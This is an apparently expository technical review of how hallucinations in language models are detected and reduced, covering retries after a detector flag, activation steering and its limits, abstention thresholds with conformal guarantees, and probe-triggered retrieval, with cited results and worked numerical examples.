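Drawing a second answer only when the detector flags the first takes less computation. Suresh and colleagues tried this with CLAP, their detector that reads every layer, and generated the second answer with DoLa, a method that compares the next-word probabilities at the last layer with those computed from earlier layers. Over several models and datasets, 42.1% of the ordinary answers were correct. Always using DoLa gave 49.1%, and using it only on flagged answers gave 53.8%. Randomly sampling the second answer instead of using DoLa gave similar gains.

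The average covers two kinds of question. StrategyQA consists of yes-no questions, so flagging one answer as wrong implies that the other is right. Accuracy on it rose from 43.4% to 64.8% for Alpaca-7B, though DoLa without a detector already reached 60.5%. On TriviaQA, flagging an answer doesn't reveal the right one. Accuracy there rose from 14.6% to 31.0% for Vicuna-7B and from 34.2% to 41.9% for Alpaca-7B, but fell from 57.3% to 56.3% for LLaMA-7B.

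Suresh and colleagues also let the system decline to answer if CLAP flagged both its first answer and its retry. It then withheld 27.0% of its answers, and 65.7% of the rest were correct. When it declined after the first flag instead, it withheld 51.5%, and 67.6% of the rest were correct. The retry therefore added about 15 right answers and 9 wrong ones per 100 questions.

### Three groups of errors

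What can correct an error depends on whether the model has stored the right answer and how readily it produces it.

| The right answer is | Example | What can correct the error |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, and the model usually gives it | Llama 3.1 8B answers "Polar bear" when asked for Greenland's national animal, but "Arctic fox" after a change of prompt | A clearer prompt, or a vote among samples |
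| Stored, but the model seldom gives it | "Blaenavon", once in 30 answers | Reasoning before answering, or many samples and a good way of choosing |
| Absent | A birthday that the training data never mentioned | An outside source, or else abstention |

The Greenland example comes from Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They took questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts and asked them again with altered prompts. Some prompts contained false answers to other questions, while others only asked for factual and precise answers. The models then got 4% to 24% of the questions wrong. Adding an instruction to be factual whatever the problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, but only 1% to 3% of errors on questions the model had got wrong in all six attempts.

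Simhi and colleagues left out the questions between these extremes. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this middle group is in bigger models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model also answered four questions about it, two of them reversed. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

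GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. Letting the models reason first reduced the failures to 11% or 12%. In models built to reason, doing so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and at most 20% of those not stored. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones, but usually not when the models could choose from a list of answers, so the models often had the fact but failed to produce it.

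The method makes the middle group look larger than a looser definition of "known" would, because a fact counts as stored after one success with a helpful passage but counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The facts come from Wikipedia, the sort of text developers are most likely to train on, so the absent group would be larger for obscure facts. It is also larger in small models. The version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

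Reasoning can also introduce errors. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning lets models recall facts they otherwise practically could not, but that inventing facts along the way makes a wrong final answer more likely. Favouring lines of reasoning without invented facts improved accuracy, so a detector could help by checking the intermediate steps. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that rewarding correct answers in training can teach them to recall more.

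Flagging an answer as wrong does not show whether the model holds the right one, and sampling settles this only in part. The model may have stored a correct answer that never appears in 1,000 samples, and a correct answer that appears once may be a guess. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict the pattern of a model's 30 answers from the hidden states of a single answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.84 for questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.67 for those where the model kept repeating one wrong answer. A vote among samples can't correct these repeated errors, some of which probably come from strong stored associations.

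## Changing the hidden states to change the answer

Drawing more samples doesn't help when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, even if the right one is stored in its weights. Researchers have therefore tried to change the computation that produces the answer. If a probe finds a direction that separates correct answers from hallucinations, they can try steering, which means pushing the hidden state towards the correct side while the model runs.

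### How steering works

Steering has three steps:

1. Estimate a direction *v*, usually by subtracting the mean hidden state of one group of examples from that of another, such as false answers from correct ones.
2. While the model runs, replace the hidden state *h* with *h* + α*v* at chosen layers and tokens. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the push.
3. Let the model continue. Later layers compute from the changed state, so the probabilities of the next words change too.

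In the earlier example with eight answers, the direction from correct to false answers was (2, 1), and the probe flagged any hidden state (*x*, *y*) with 2*x* + *y* above 8.5. Setting α to −1 moves a false answer from (4, 5) to (2, 4), which lowers its score from 13 to 8. The probe would no longer flag the answer, but we can't tell from this whether the model would write a different one.

The effect depends on where and how strongly the hidden states are pushed. Huang distinguishes changing the hidden state only at the last token of the prompt, which directly affects the first word of the answer, from changing it at every new token as the model writes. The right strength, α, varies between models. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) needed an α of 15 for a Gemma model, 5 for a Qwen model and 1 for a Llama model. When they pushed Gemma too hard, it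 wrote "Paris Paris Paris". Any large push changes a model's output in some way, so a fair experiment also tries random vectors of the same length for comparison.

Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues had already altered hidden states to control a model's output in 2019, but their method needed repeated forward and backward passes through the model while generating text. Adding a fixed vector takes almost no extra computation.

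### Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used steering to make models more truthful. They worked with TruthfulQA, a dataset of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs.

They steered attention heads instead of whole hidden states. For each of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B, they trained a linear probe on the head's output at the last token of each pair. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best was 83.3% accurate. They kept the 48 best heads and changed each one's output *x* to

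*x* + ασθ,

where θ is the direction from the mean of the false answers to the mean of the true ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. They set α to 15, which moves each head far outside its usual range, and repeated the change at every new token. Neither σ nor θ depends on the question, so the whole intervention amounts to adding one constant vector per layer. A developer can store these vectors in the model's weights.

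Two judge models scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative, so the main metric multiplies the two rates. The table includes Alpaca and Vicuna, two assistants made from LLaMA-7B. The informativeness column is the main metric divided by the truthfulness rate.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Informative | Multiple choice |
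|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 97% | 25.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, steered | 49.1% | 43.5% | 89% | 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 99% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca, steered | 66.6% | 65.1% | 98% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 93% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6% | 74.0% | 84% | 38.9% |

The gains are too large to come from evasive answers alone, and Alpaca lost almost no informativeness. Steering LLaMA-7B along random directions gave 31.2% on the main metric, so the direction matters. However, accuracy rose much less on the multiple-choice test, where the model ranks the listed answers by probability and can't avoid the question. LLaMA-7B's truthfulness rose by 17.5 points when it wrote freely, but its multiple-choice accuracy rose by only 0.2. Much of the improvement may therefore be in how the model responds to a leading question, not in which answer it assigns the highest probability.

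Raising α increases the number of "I have no comment" answers, and the main metric rises at first and then falls. Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. On a sample of web pages, it lowered the probability the model gave to the actual next token by a geometric average of about 27% for LLaMA-7B and about 52% for Vicuna. Including some TruthfulQA questions and their answers in LLaMA-7B's prompt worked better than steering (49.5% on the main metric), and doing both gave 51.4%.

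Li and colleagues also compared steering directions. Even in this successful case, the probe's own weights, which were fitted for detection, worked less well than the difference of means (34.8% compared with 42.3%).

The researchers also applied the TruthfulQA directions to other datasets without retuning. On two of them, the model was scored correct when it gave the right answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. These gains are small, but they are better evidence of factual improvement than the TruthfulQA scores, because the model can't raise its accuracy by giving evasive answers.

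TruthfulQA may also suit a fixed vector unusually well. Unlike errors on trivia, errors on TruthfulQA have a common cause. The model repeats what many people wrongly believe, so one push away from popular belief could help with many questions.

### Seven models and no corrections

In *Detection Without Correction*, Dip Roy and colleagues tested whether a direction that detects hallucinations can also correct them. They asked seven models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million weights to Qwen2.5-7B, the same 500 TriviaQA questions. For each model, they took the layer where a probe worked best and computed the difference between the mean hidden states of wrong and right answers. They added this vector at the end of the question, before the model answered, at strengths of 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations in both directions. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model,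 strength and direction.

This intervention was much weaker than Li and colleagues' method, which changes 48 heads at every token. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that intervening at a single layer and position may be too little, and that they can't tell from their results whether the direction has no causal role or the push was badly calibrated.

A correction rate of exactly zero is also suspicious. The seven models gave about 2,550 wrong answers in total, and trying six strengths on each answer gives roughly 15,000 attempts. If pushing the hidden states only scrambled the answers, and one in a thousand came out right by luck, we would expect about 15 corrections. Roy and colleagues report that the rate stayed at zero when the models sampled their answers at random, although Suresh and colleagues found that simply sampling a second answer corrects some trivia errors.

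The edit may have hardly changed the answers, or the software may not have applied it. Roy and colleagues mention that a common way of loading large models makes this kind of code fail silently, and say they avoided it when they collected hidden states. But they don't report how many answers the steering changed, or what a random vector of the same length did. Without those numbers, the zero result is weak evidence about the direction.

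### Output confidence and the signal before the first word

Roy and colleagues also compared their probes with output confidence. The table shows AUROCs, where "best probe" is the highest score over the first five positions, starting at the end of the question.

| Model | Best probe | Output confidence | Probe before the first word | Probe four tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million weights) | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 | 0.633 |
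| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 | 0.551 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 | 0.647 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 | 0.592 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 | 0.601 |

In Roy and colleagues' tests, output confidence beat the best probe in the five larger models, by 0.101 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.081 for Qwen2.5-7B. (The abstract gives 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B, which is the gap between output confidence and the probe's score four tokens in.) Wang found instead that probes beat the output signals on financial questions. Training set size may explain part of the difference, because Roy and colleagues trained their probes on at most 500 examples, while output confidence needs no training examples.

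Roy and colleagues argue that the probe's real advantage is timing, because it can flag a question before the model has written anything. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was higher before the first word than four tokens later, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.038. They write that the result for Pythia-1.4B survives a correction for running seven tests, but that would require a p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The AUROC before the first word is also low, at most 0.663. An early warning doesn't require a probe either. The model computes its probabilities for the first word at the same position, so software can check how spread out they are before showing anything to the user.

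### Medical questions with random controls

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with the controls that Roy and colleagues left out. They gave three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 21,000 questions each from four medical datasets. In all four models, linear probes on the neurons of one layer detected wrong answers better than output confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86.

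For steering, they held out a fifth of the questions and tried three targets: the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, the main direction of variation in the activations, and the difference of means. They compared these with random neurons, unrelated directions and a steering strength of zero.

Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on the study's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Stronger steering did not make the right answer more probable. Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, targeted steering was never significantly better than the controls.

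On one dataset, the held-out questions included only about 18 to 68 wrong answers per model, so those comparisons had little chance of detecting an effect. The two sets of medical exam questions had about 220 to 1,500 wrong answers per model, so the null result is more convincing there. The null result is also more informative than Roy and colleagues' zero, because these edits did change the output, by about as much as arbitrary edits would.

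The detection scores may overstate how much information about correctness the hidden states offered for steering. Vankadaru and colleagues computed the scores over all four datasets together, and error rates differed greatly between datasets. BioMistral-7B got 61% of the questions in one dataset wrong and under 5% in another, so a probe could score well by recognising which dataset a question came from. When they trained and tested a detector on a single set of exam questions, its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.72 for the three medical models. Any steering direction learned from the pooled questions would partly reflect differences between the datasets, and there is no reason to expect that moving the hidden states along it would produce a correct diagnosis.

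### Why a readable signal need not be a lever

A simple example shows how a probe can work perfectly even though steering along its direction corrects nothing. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the model is unsure and 0 otherwise. Each question has two candidate answers, and the model writes the alphabetically earlier one if the second number is positive and the later one if it is negative.

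| Question | Candidates | Hidden state | The model writes | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra, Sydney | (0, 1) | Canberra | Yes |
| Capital of Kazakhstan | Almaty, Astana | (0, −1) | Astana | Yes |
| Capital of Turkey | Ankara, Istanbul | (1, −1) | Istanbul | No |
| Capital of New Zealand | Auckland, Wellington | (1, 1) | Auckland | No |

The correct answers have mean (0, 0) and the wrong ones have mean (1, 0), so the difference is *v* = (1, 0). A probe along *v* has an AUROC of 1.0. Steering by subtracting *v* changes the state for Turkey to (0, −1). The model still writes "Istanbul", but the probe no longer flags the answer.

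We would have to add 2 to the second number to correct the error about Turkey and subtract 2 to correct the one about New Zealand. These changes average to zero, so no fixed vector corrects both, and choosing the right sign for a new question requires knowing the answer.

Steering along *v* can still affect whether the model answers at all. Suppose the model declines to answer whenever the first number reaches 2. Adding *v* once would then make it decline the questions about Turkey and New Zealand and still answer the other two. The direction that detects doubt would be a lever for caution but not for facts. (A real model's later layers might use the doubt signal in other ways, so the example shows only that we can't infer control from detection.)

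Galeone and colleagues found something similar in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.0. But when they steered along the difference of means, the model refused less often and fabricated more.

They made the model more cautious by pushing its hidden states along a direction taken from its output weights. This direction raises the probability of openings such as "Unfortunately", and they tilted it 15° towards words that begin a refusal. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". On 55 questions about real things, the model lost one correct answer and gained none. The tilt may not have mattered much, since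 in a smaller trial with 20 invented names the model refused 17 with the original direction and 18 with the tilted one.

A direction in the hidden states can be used both to predict an output and to change it when the output depends directly on that direction. Galeone and colleagues found one direction that predicted whether Gemma would wrap its data output in formatting marks, and pushing the hidden states along it removed the marks every time. The formatting choice is the same for every question, whereas the right answer differs from one question to the next.

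Experiments that steer confidence also mostly change whether a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes steering Gemma 3 27B along the difference between its high-confidence and low-confidence states. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at one extreme and 7.0% at the other, as probability moved between the option to abstain and the answer options. Models also became more or less likely to answer when Ferrando and colleagues steered features for known names and when Gao and colleagues scaled their H-neurons.

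### Errors on facts the model has stored

The best evidence that steering can correct factual errors comes from cases where the model already has the right answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorted the errors of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B by whether the model had the relevant fact. To produce errors on facts a model had, they altered the prompts for questions it consistently answered correctly, as in Simhi's 2024 study. Steering reduced these errors by up to 22%, compared with less than 8% on questions that the models had consistently got wrong.

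Simhi and colleagues use the difference to check their sorting, reasoning that steering can only bring out a fact that is already in the weights. If so, the small gain on "unknown" questions comes either from facts that direct questioning missed or from luck.

The 22% result shows that steering can correct factual errors, but these errors were easy to correct. The altered prompts had led the models away from answers they normally gave, so steering may only have undone the prompt's effect. In the 2024 study, an instruction to be factual had corrected up to half of such errors without any change to the hidden states. *HACK* found that general-purpose methods did disproportionately badly on errors that a model made with high certainty despite knowing the answer. A method that used probes trained on these cases did 1% to 5% better.

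### Steering that depends on the hidden state

In the example of the four capitals, no fixed vector could correct both errors, because they needed opposite pushes. Newer methods compute the push from the current hidden state instead. Huang writes the two kinds of steering as

fixed: α*Pv*  state-dependent: *B a*(*h*).

In the fixed version, *P* removes unwanted components from *v*, but the change is still the same for every question. In the state-dependent version, the columns of *B* are a few chosen directions, and *a*(*h*) sets how far to move along each one. This version could raise the second number for Turkey and lower it for New Zealand.

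This works only if *h* contains the information that *a* needs. Suppose a third number in the hidden state held the right answer, but the model wasn't using it. A state-dependent method could copy that number into the second one and correct both errors. If the model had never learned the capital of New Zealand, there would be nothing to copy. State-dependent steering might therefore recover hidden knowledge, such as the right answers that Gekhman and colleagues' probes ranked first although the models never wrote them.

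*Learning to Steer* (2025) shows why the vector added to a model's hidden states should depend on the input. It tested models on whether an object was in a picture. Adding the same average vector for every picture lowered accuracy about as much as adding a random one. A vector built for each picture from the right answer and the hallucinated one reduced hallucinations significantly, but building it requires knowing the right answer. A method that learns to predict this vector from the input also reduced hallucinations. In this task the picture contains the evidence, so steering only has to make the model use it.

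Results on text show less clearly whether steering improves a model's recall of facts. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats each layer as approximately linear near the current hidden state and uses control theory to calculate an adjustment that keeps the state close to a target. On TruthfulQA, this raised the combined truthfulness and informativeness score of Llama-3-8B by about 17%, while over 96% of answers remained informative. The method seems to avoid the evasiveness that Li and colleagues' steering introduced. But TruthfulQA tests whether a model resists common misconceptions, so a model can score higher without recalling facts better. *IDEEA* (2026), which groups inputs by their activations and steers them accordingly, also uses TruthfulQA as its main benchmark.

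In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), replacing an adaptive push with a fixed vector lowered Gemma 2 9B's average accuracy from 83.96% to 82.05%. Steering randomly chosen activations lowered it further, to 79.08%. The adaptive part therefore added about two points on these tasks, which were common-sense reasoning and mathematics, where the model has to work out the answer. Other methods vary only the strength of the push, because the same strength can be too weak for one input and too strong for another, as *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes from earlier studies.

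Some recent methods try to limit side effects by rotating the hidden state within a plane, which keeps its length the same, or by avoiding directions that would disturb the model's attention. Huang points out that neither property guarantees that the change leaves the model's other answers intact, because the remaining layers still process the changed state. Huang also doesn't count changes in sentiment or style as evidence of factual improvement.

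To find out whether steering improves factual accuracy, Huang proposes separately measuring the share of wrong answers that become right (the repair rate) and the share of right answers that become wrong (the harm rate). Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. If steering repairs 10% of the wrong answers and harms 7% of the right ones, the model gains 40 correct answers and loses 42.

Software could use a detector to choose which questions to steer, even if the detector's own direction is useless for steering. Suppose the detector flags 72% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the software steers only the flagged questions. At the same repair and harm rates, steering would gain about 29 correct answers and lose about 4.

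The real gain would probably be smaller, because detectors don't flag all errors equally well. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, the easiest errors to detect were guesses about people the model knew little about. The model is least likely to have a stored answer in these cases, so steering couldn't correct the answers to most of the questions sent for steering.

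## Withholding the answer or looking it up

Steering can't supply a fact the model never stored, and missing facts cause the errors that detectors catch most easily. A system that flags such an answer can withhold it or search for the fact elsewhere. Both options require a threshold on the detector's score, which determines how many correct answers the system gives up for each error it avoids.

### From a score to a decision

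Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements, 50 of them false, and a detector catches 70% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. Those rates are about as good as the best probes achieve on long answers. The detector flags 35 false statements and 95 true ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 27%. Precision is low because only one statement in 20 is false. If half the statements were false, the same detector would correctly flag 350 and wrongly flag 50, a precision of 88%.

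If the scores of true and false statements follow two bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.90. We can then calculate the results of other thresholds on the original 1,000 statements.

| Share of true statements flagged | False statements withheld | True statements withheld | Precision | Error rate in what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 5.0% |
| 2% | 20 | 19 | 51% | 3.1% |
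| 10% | 35 | 95 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 42 | 190 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 47 | 380 | 11% | 0.5% |

Removing each further error means withholding more true statements than removing the one before. Raising the share of true statements withheld from 2% to 10% removes 15 more errors and loses 76 more true statements, about five for each error. Raising it from 10% to 20% removes only seven more errors and loses another 95 true statements, about 14 for each error.

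The best threshold therefore depends on how much harm an error does. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence target of 0.9, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. At the 10% setting, withholding 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones gains 35 × 9 − 95 = 220 points. The gain is 161 points at 2% and 188 at 20%.

### Stopping when the probe fires

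Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If their probe scored any token above 0.5, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". The last column of the table can be calculated from the other four.

| Model | Accuracy of answers given, before | After | Questions answered, before | After | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
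| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 48.8% | 10.1% | 2.2% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9% | 50.4% | 76.1% | 19.1% | 55% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 18.6% | 37.6% | 29.5% | 7.6% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.1% | 23.2% | 59.8% | 9.2% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.5% | 11.3% | 79.4% | 11.2% | 71% |

Out of 1,000 questions, Llama-3.3-70B got 212 right and 549 wrong without the probe, and declined the rest. With the probe, it got 96 right and 95 wrong. About 80% of the answers the probe interrupted were wrong, mainly because most of the model's answers to these questions were wrong anyway.

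The probe removed 83% of the errors and 55% of the right answers. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would remove as many errors while losing only about 20% of the right answers, so the probe must separate right from wrong less well here than on long answers. The stopping rule may contribute to the false alarms, since every token is another chance for one. Obeso and colleagues call the trade-off impractical for users who want both accurate and helpful answers.

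Huang recommends separately reporting the share of questions a model answers, its error rate on those answers, and its error rate on all questions asked. With the probe, Llama-3.3-70B was wrong in 49.6% of the answers it gave, but it answered so few questions that it was wrong on only 9.5% of all questions. Someone who saw only the 9.5% might think the system was reliable.

### Training the model to decline

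Software that interrupts an answer has to run a detector all the time. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, instead trained the effect of steering into a model's weights, so that the model declines by itself. Their method, CASAL, has three steps:

1. Ask the model each training question ten times. Questions it gets right at least seven times count as known, and those it gets wrong at least seven times count as unknown. The rest are left out.
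2. Take the hidden state at the last token of each question, at one chosen layer, and compute the difference *v* between the unknown mean and the known mean. The target for an unknown question is its hidden state plus α*v*, and the target for a known question is its hidden state minus α*v*.
3. Train that one layer to produce the targets, by minimising the squared distance between its output and the target, and put the trained layer back into the model.

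In the earlier example with four capitals, the first number in the hidden state was 1 when the model was unsure, and the model declined to answer when that number reached 2. CASAL would train the layer to set that number to 2 for the questions where the model was unsure. This wouldn't teach the model the capital of Turkey, but the model would decline to answer instead of guessing.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the model tried to answer questions whose answers it didn't know. They compared CASAL with preference training (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one.

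| Test questions | Training | Unknown questions attempted | Known questions refused | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, from the web | None | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| | DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| | CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |
| PopQA | None | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
| | DPO | 24.9% | 19.2% | 84.0% |
| | CASAL | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |

CASAL did about as well as preference training and lost 6 to 7 points of accuracy on known questions. Its main advantage is that it needs about a thirtieth of the computation per token that training small adapters takes, because it never runs the rest of the model during training. With 640 examples, it matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed.

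Yang and colleagues also report that a model trained on TriviaQA attempted only 11.7% of unknown questions in EntityQA, a different dataset, down from 50.7%. The size of that drop is doubtful because the untrained model's attempt rate and accuracy on EntityQA match its figures for TriviaQA's web questions exactly, and another table in the paper gives a different EntityQA accuracy. The trained model's 11.7% is still better than the 18.3% for preference training.

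CASAL's labels come from the question, so it teaches the model which questions to avoid, not which answers are false. It may also miss errors that come from strong stored associations. Cheang and colleagues' refusal training worked on only 33% of such errors, compared with 82% of guesses. Yang and colleagues tested only short answers.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Unlike these methods, conformal methods guarantee a particular error rate, by choosing the threshold from labelled examples. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes an abstention rule in which the system declines to answer whenever its confidence score is below λ, with λ set to keep its hallucination rate below a chosen level α.

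Suppose we want errors on at most 5% of questions and have 999 questions for which we know whether the model's answer is right. We pick the loosest threshold at which the system answers no more than 49 of them wrongly. In general, with *n* labelled questions, the rule is

(errors + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

which here gives 50/1,000.

To see why this works, we can imagine adding the new question to the other 999 and finding the loosest threshold that allows at most 50 errors among all 1,000. Our threshold is at least as strict, because the new question can add only one error to the 49. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, it has at most a 5% chance of being one of the errors. The guarantee holds even with a poor detector, but the system has to decline more often.

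*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to a score based on how similar a model's sampled answers are. The hallucination rate reliably stayed within the bound on several question sets. On a dataset with long responses, this method abstained much less often than methods that used output confidence, and on TriviaQA they all performed about equally well.

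The 5% in this calculation is the rate per question asked, so a system could meet it by answering a tenth of the questions and getting half of those wrong. Controlling the error rate among the answers given is harder, because tightening the threshold can raise that rate if it removes proportionally more right answers than wrong ones. The proof above doesn't apply, since it assumes that errors never increase as the threshold tightens. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) controls the error rate among the answers given, with a guarantee that holds approximately for large calibration sets.

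For long answers, conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, removes individual claims instead of declining to answer. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes splitting the response into claims, giving each a risk score, and keeping those at or below a threshold. With 99 labelled answers and an allowed error rate (α) of 10%, we would choose the loosest threshold that leaves a false claim in at most nine of them. A new answer would then have at least a 90% probability of containing no false claims. The risk scores could come from a probe, such as Han and colleagues' claim probes. But an answer can also meet the guarantee by losing most of its content, and Huang recommends measuring how much information survives.

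Every version of the guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled questions and the new one is equally likely. Questions drawn independently from one source satisfy this, but a change in the users, the topic or the model's prompt can break it. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a case where the guarantee fails even though the questions stay the same. If developers calibrate a model while it answers alone, then use it in a group where it reads other models' answers, those answers change its scores and the guarantee no longer applies. Since most probes transfer poorly to new datasets, a threshold calibrated on trivia offers little protection on medical questions.

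Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across prompts. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), conformal factuality uses one threshold for all prompts. If 80% of questions are familiar and the rest are obscure, a system that errs on 1% of the familiar ones and 21% of the obscure ones meets a 5% target, even though its error rate on obscure questions is about four times that target.

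### Searching only when in doubt

A search can supply what the model lacks. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Searching for every question is the simplest policy, but it can make answers worse. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) gives a condition for when a search is worthwhile. If *P*ret is the chance that the search returns the right passages, *P*gen the chance that the model then answers correctly from them, and *P*param the chance that it answers correctly from memory, the system should search only when

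*P*ret · *P*gen > *P*param.

If a search succeeds 70% of the time and the model reads the results correctly 90% of the time, searching produces a correct answer 63% of the time. The system should therefore search only when the model has less than a 63% chance of answering correctly unaided. A probe is one way to estimate that chance.

*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses INSIDE's approach of measuring how much the hidden states of sampled answers differ. The system draws 20 samples at each reasoning step and searches Wikipedia if the disagreement passes a threshold. It then reads three passages separately and keeps the one that lowers the disagreement most. On two sets of questions that require combining facts, a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model scored 36.0% and 39.7% with SeaKR, against 26.5% and 30.4% with IRCoT, which searches at every step. These are F1 scores, which measure the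 overlap between the answer's words and the reference. In the paper's tests, how the system selects and uses passages contributed more to the gain than its choice of when to search.

An independent comparison was less favourable. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 methods with Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets of 500 questions each. The methods included SeaKR and a simple trigger that uses only the model's output. The trigger calculates the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each word of the answer and uses the highest value to decide whether to search.

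| Policy | Natural Questions: accuracy | Searches per question | HotpotQA: accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 0 | 28.6% | 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6% | 1.00 | 41.0% | 1.00 |
| SeaKR | 40.6% | 1.00 | 42.4% | 1.76 |
| Highest entropy | 50.6% | 0.73 | 41.4% | 0.99 |

SeaKR ran the model 14.6 times per question on Natural Questions, compared with 1.7 times for the entropy trigger. Yet Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that SeaKR's internal score was good at predicting which simple questions the model could answer unaided. SeaKR may have made poor use of this score, since it searched once for every simple question. Its search threshold probably came from the original experiments on Llama 2 and was too low for the newer model.

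The entropy trigger avoided the most searches on TriviaQA. The model answered 63.6% of questions correctly without searching and 61.0% when it always searched, so the retrieved passages lowered accuracy overall. With the trigger, it answered 65.0% correctly and averaged 0.22 searches per question. On HotpotQA, where the model seldom knows the answer, the trigger led to a search almost every time and so avoided almost none. With only 500 questions per dataset, gaps of one or two points between policies are weak evidence of a real difference.

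*Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024) trains a probe to determine whether a model should search for information. The model first reasons and answers from memory. Small neural networks then take as input the hidden states of that text at several layers, averaged over its tokens, and their combined score determines whether to search. After a search, the model answers again with the retrieved passages, and the probe determines whether it needs more. The training data contain right and wrong answers written both with and without passages, so the probe can also be applied to answers that follow a search.

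| Policy | Accuracy, Gemma 2B | Accuracy, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 29.2% | 24.4% |
| Always search once | 27.4% | 32.4% |
| Probing-RAG | 35.8% | 34.7% |

These are averages over five datasets with 2,500 questions in all. With Gemma, Probing-RAG made 1,988 searches, about 20% fewer than searching once per question. It didn't search for 57% of the questions and searched several times for 22%. Baek and colleagues also counted how often searching replaced a correct answer from memory with a wrong one. Always searching did this to 18% of the correct answers on TriviaQA and 26% on HotpotQA, while Probing-RAG did it to about 9% on both. Probing-RAG beat always searching by 8.4 points with Gemma but only 2.3 with Mistral, which made better use of the retrieved passages.

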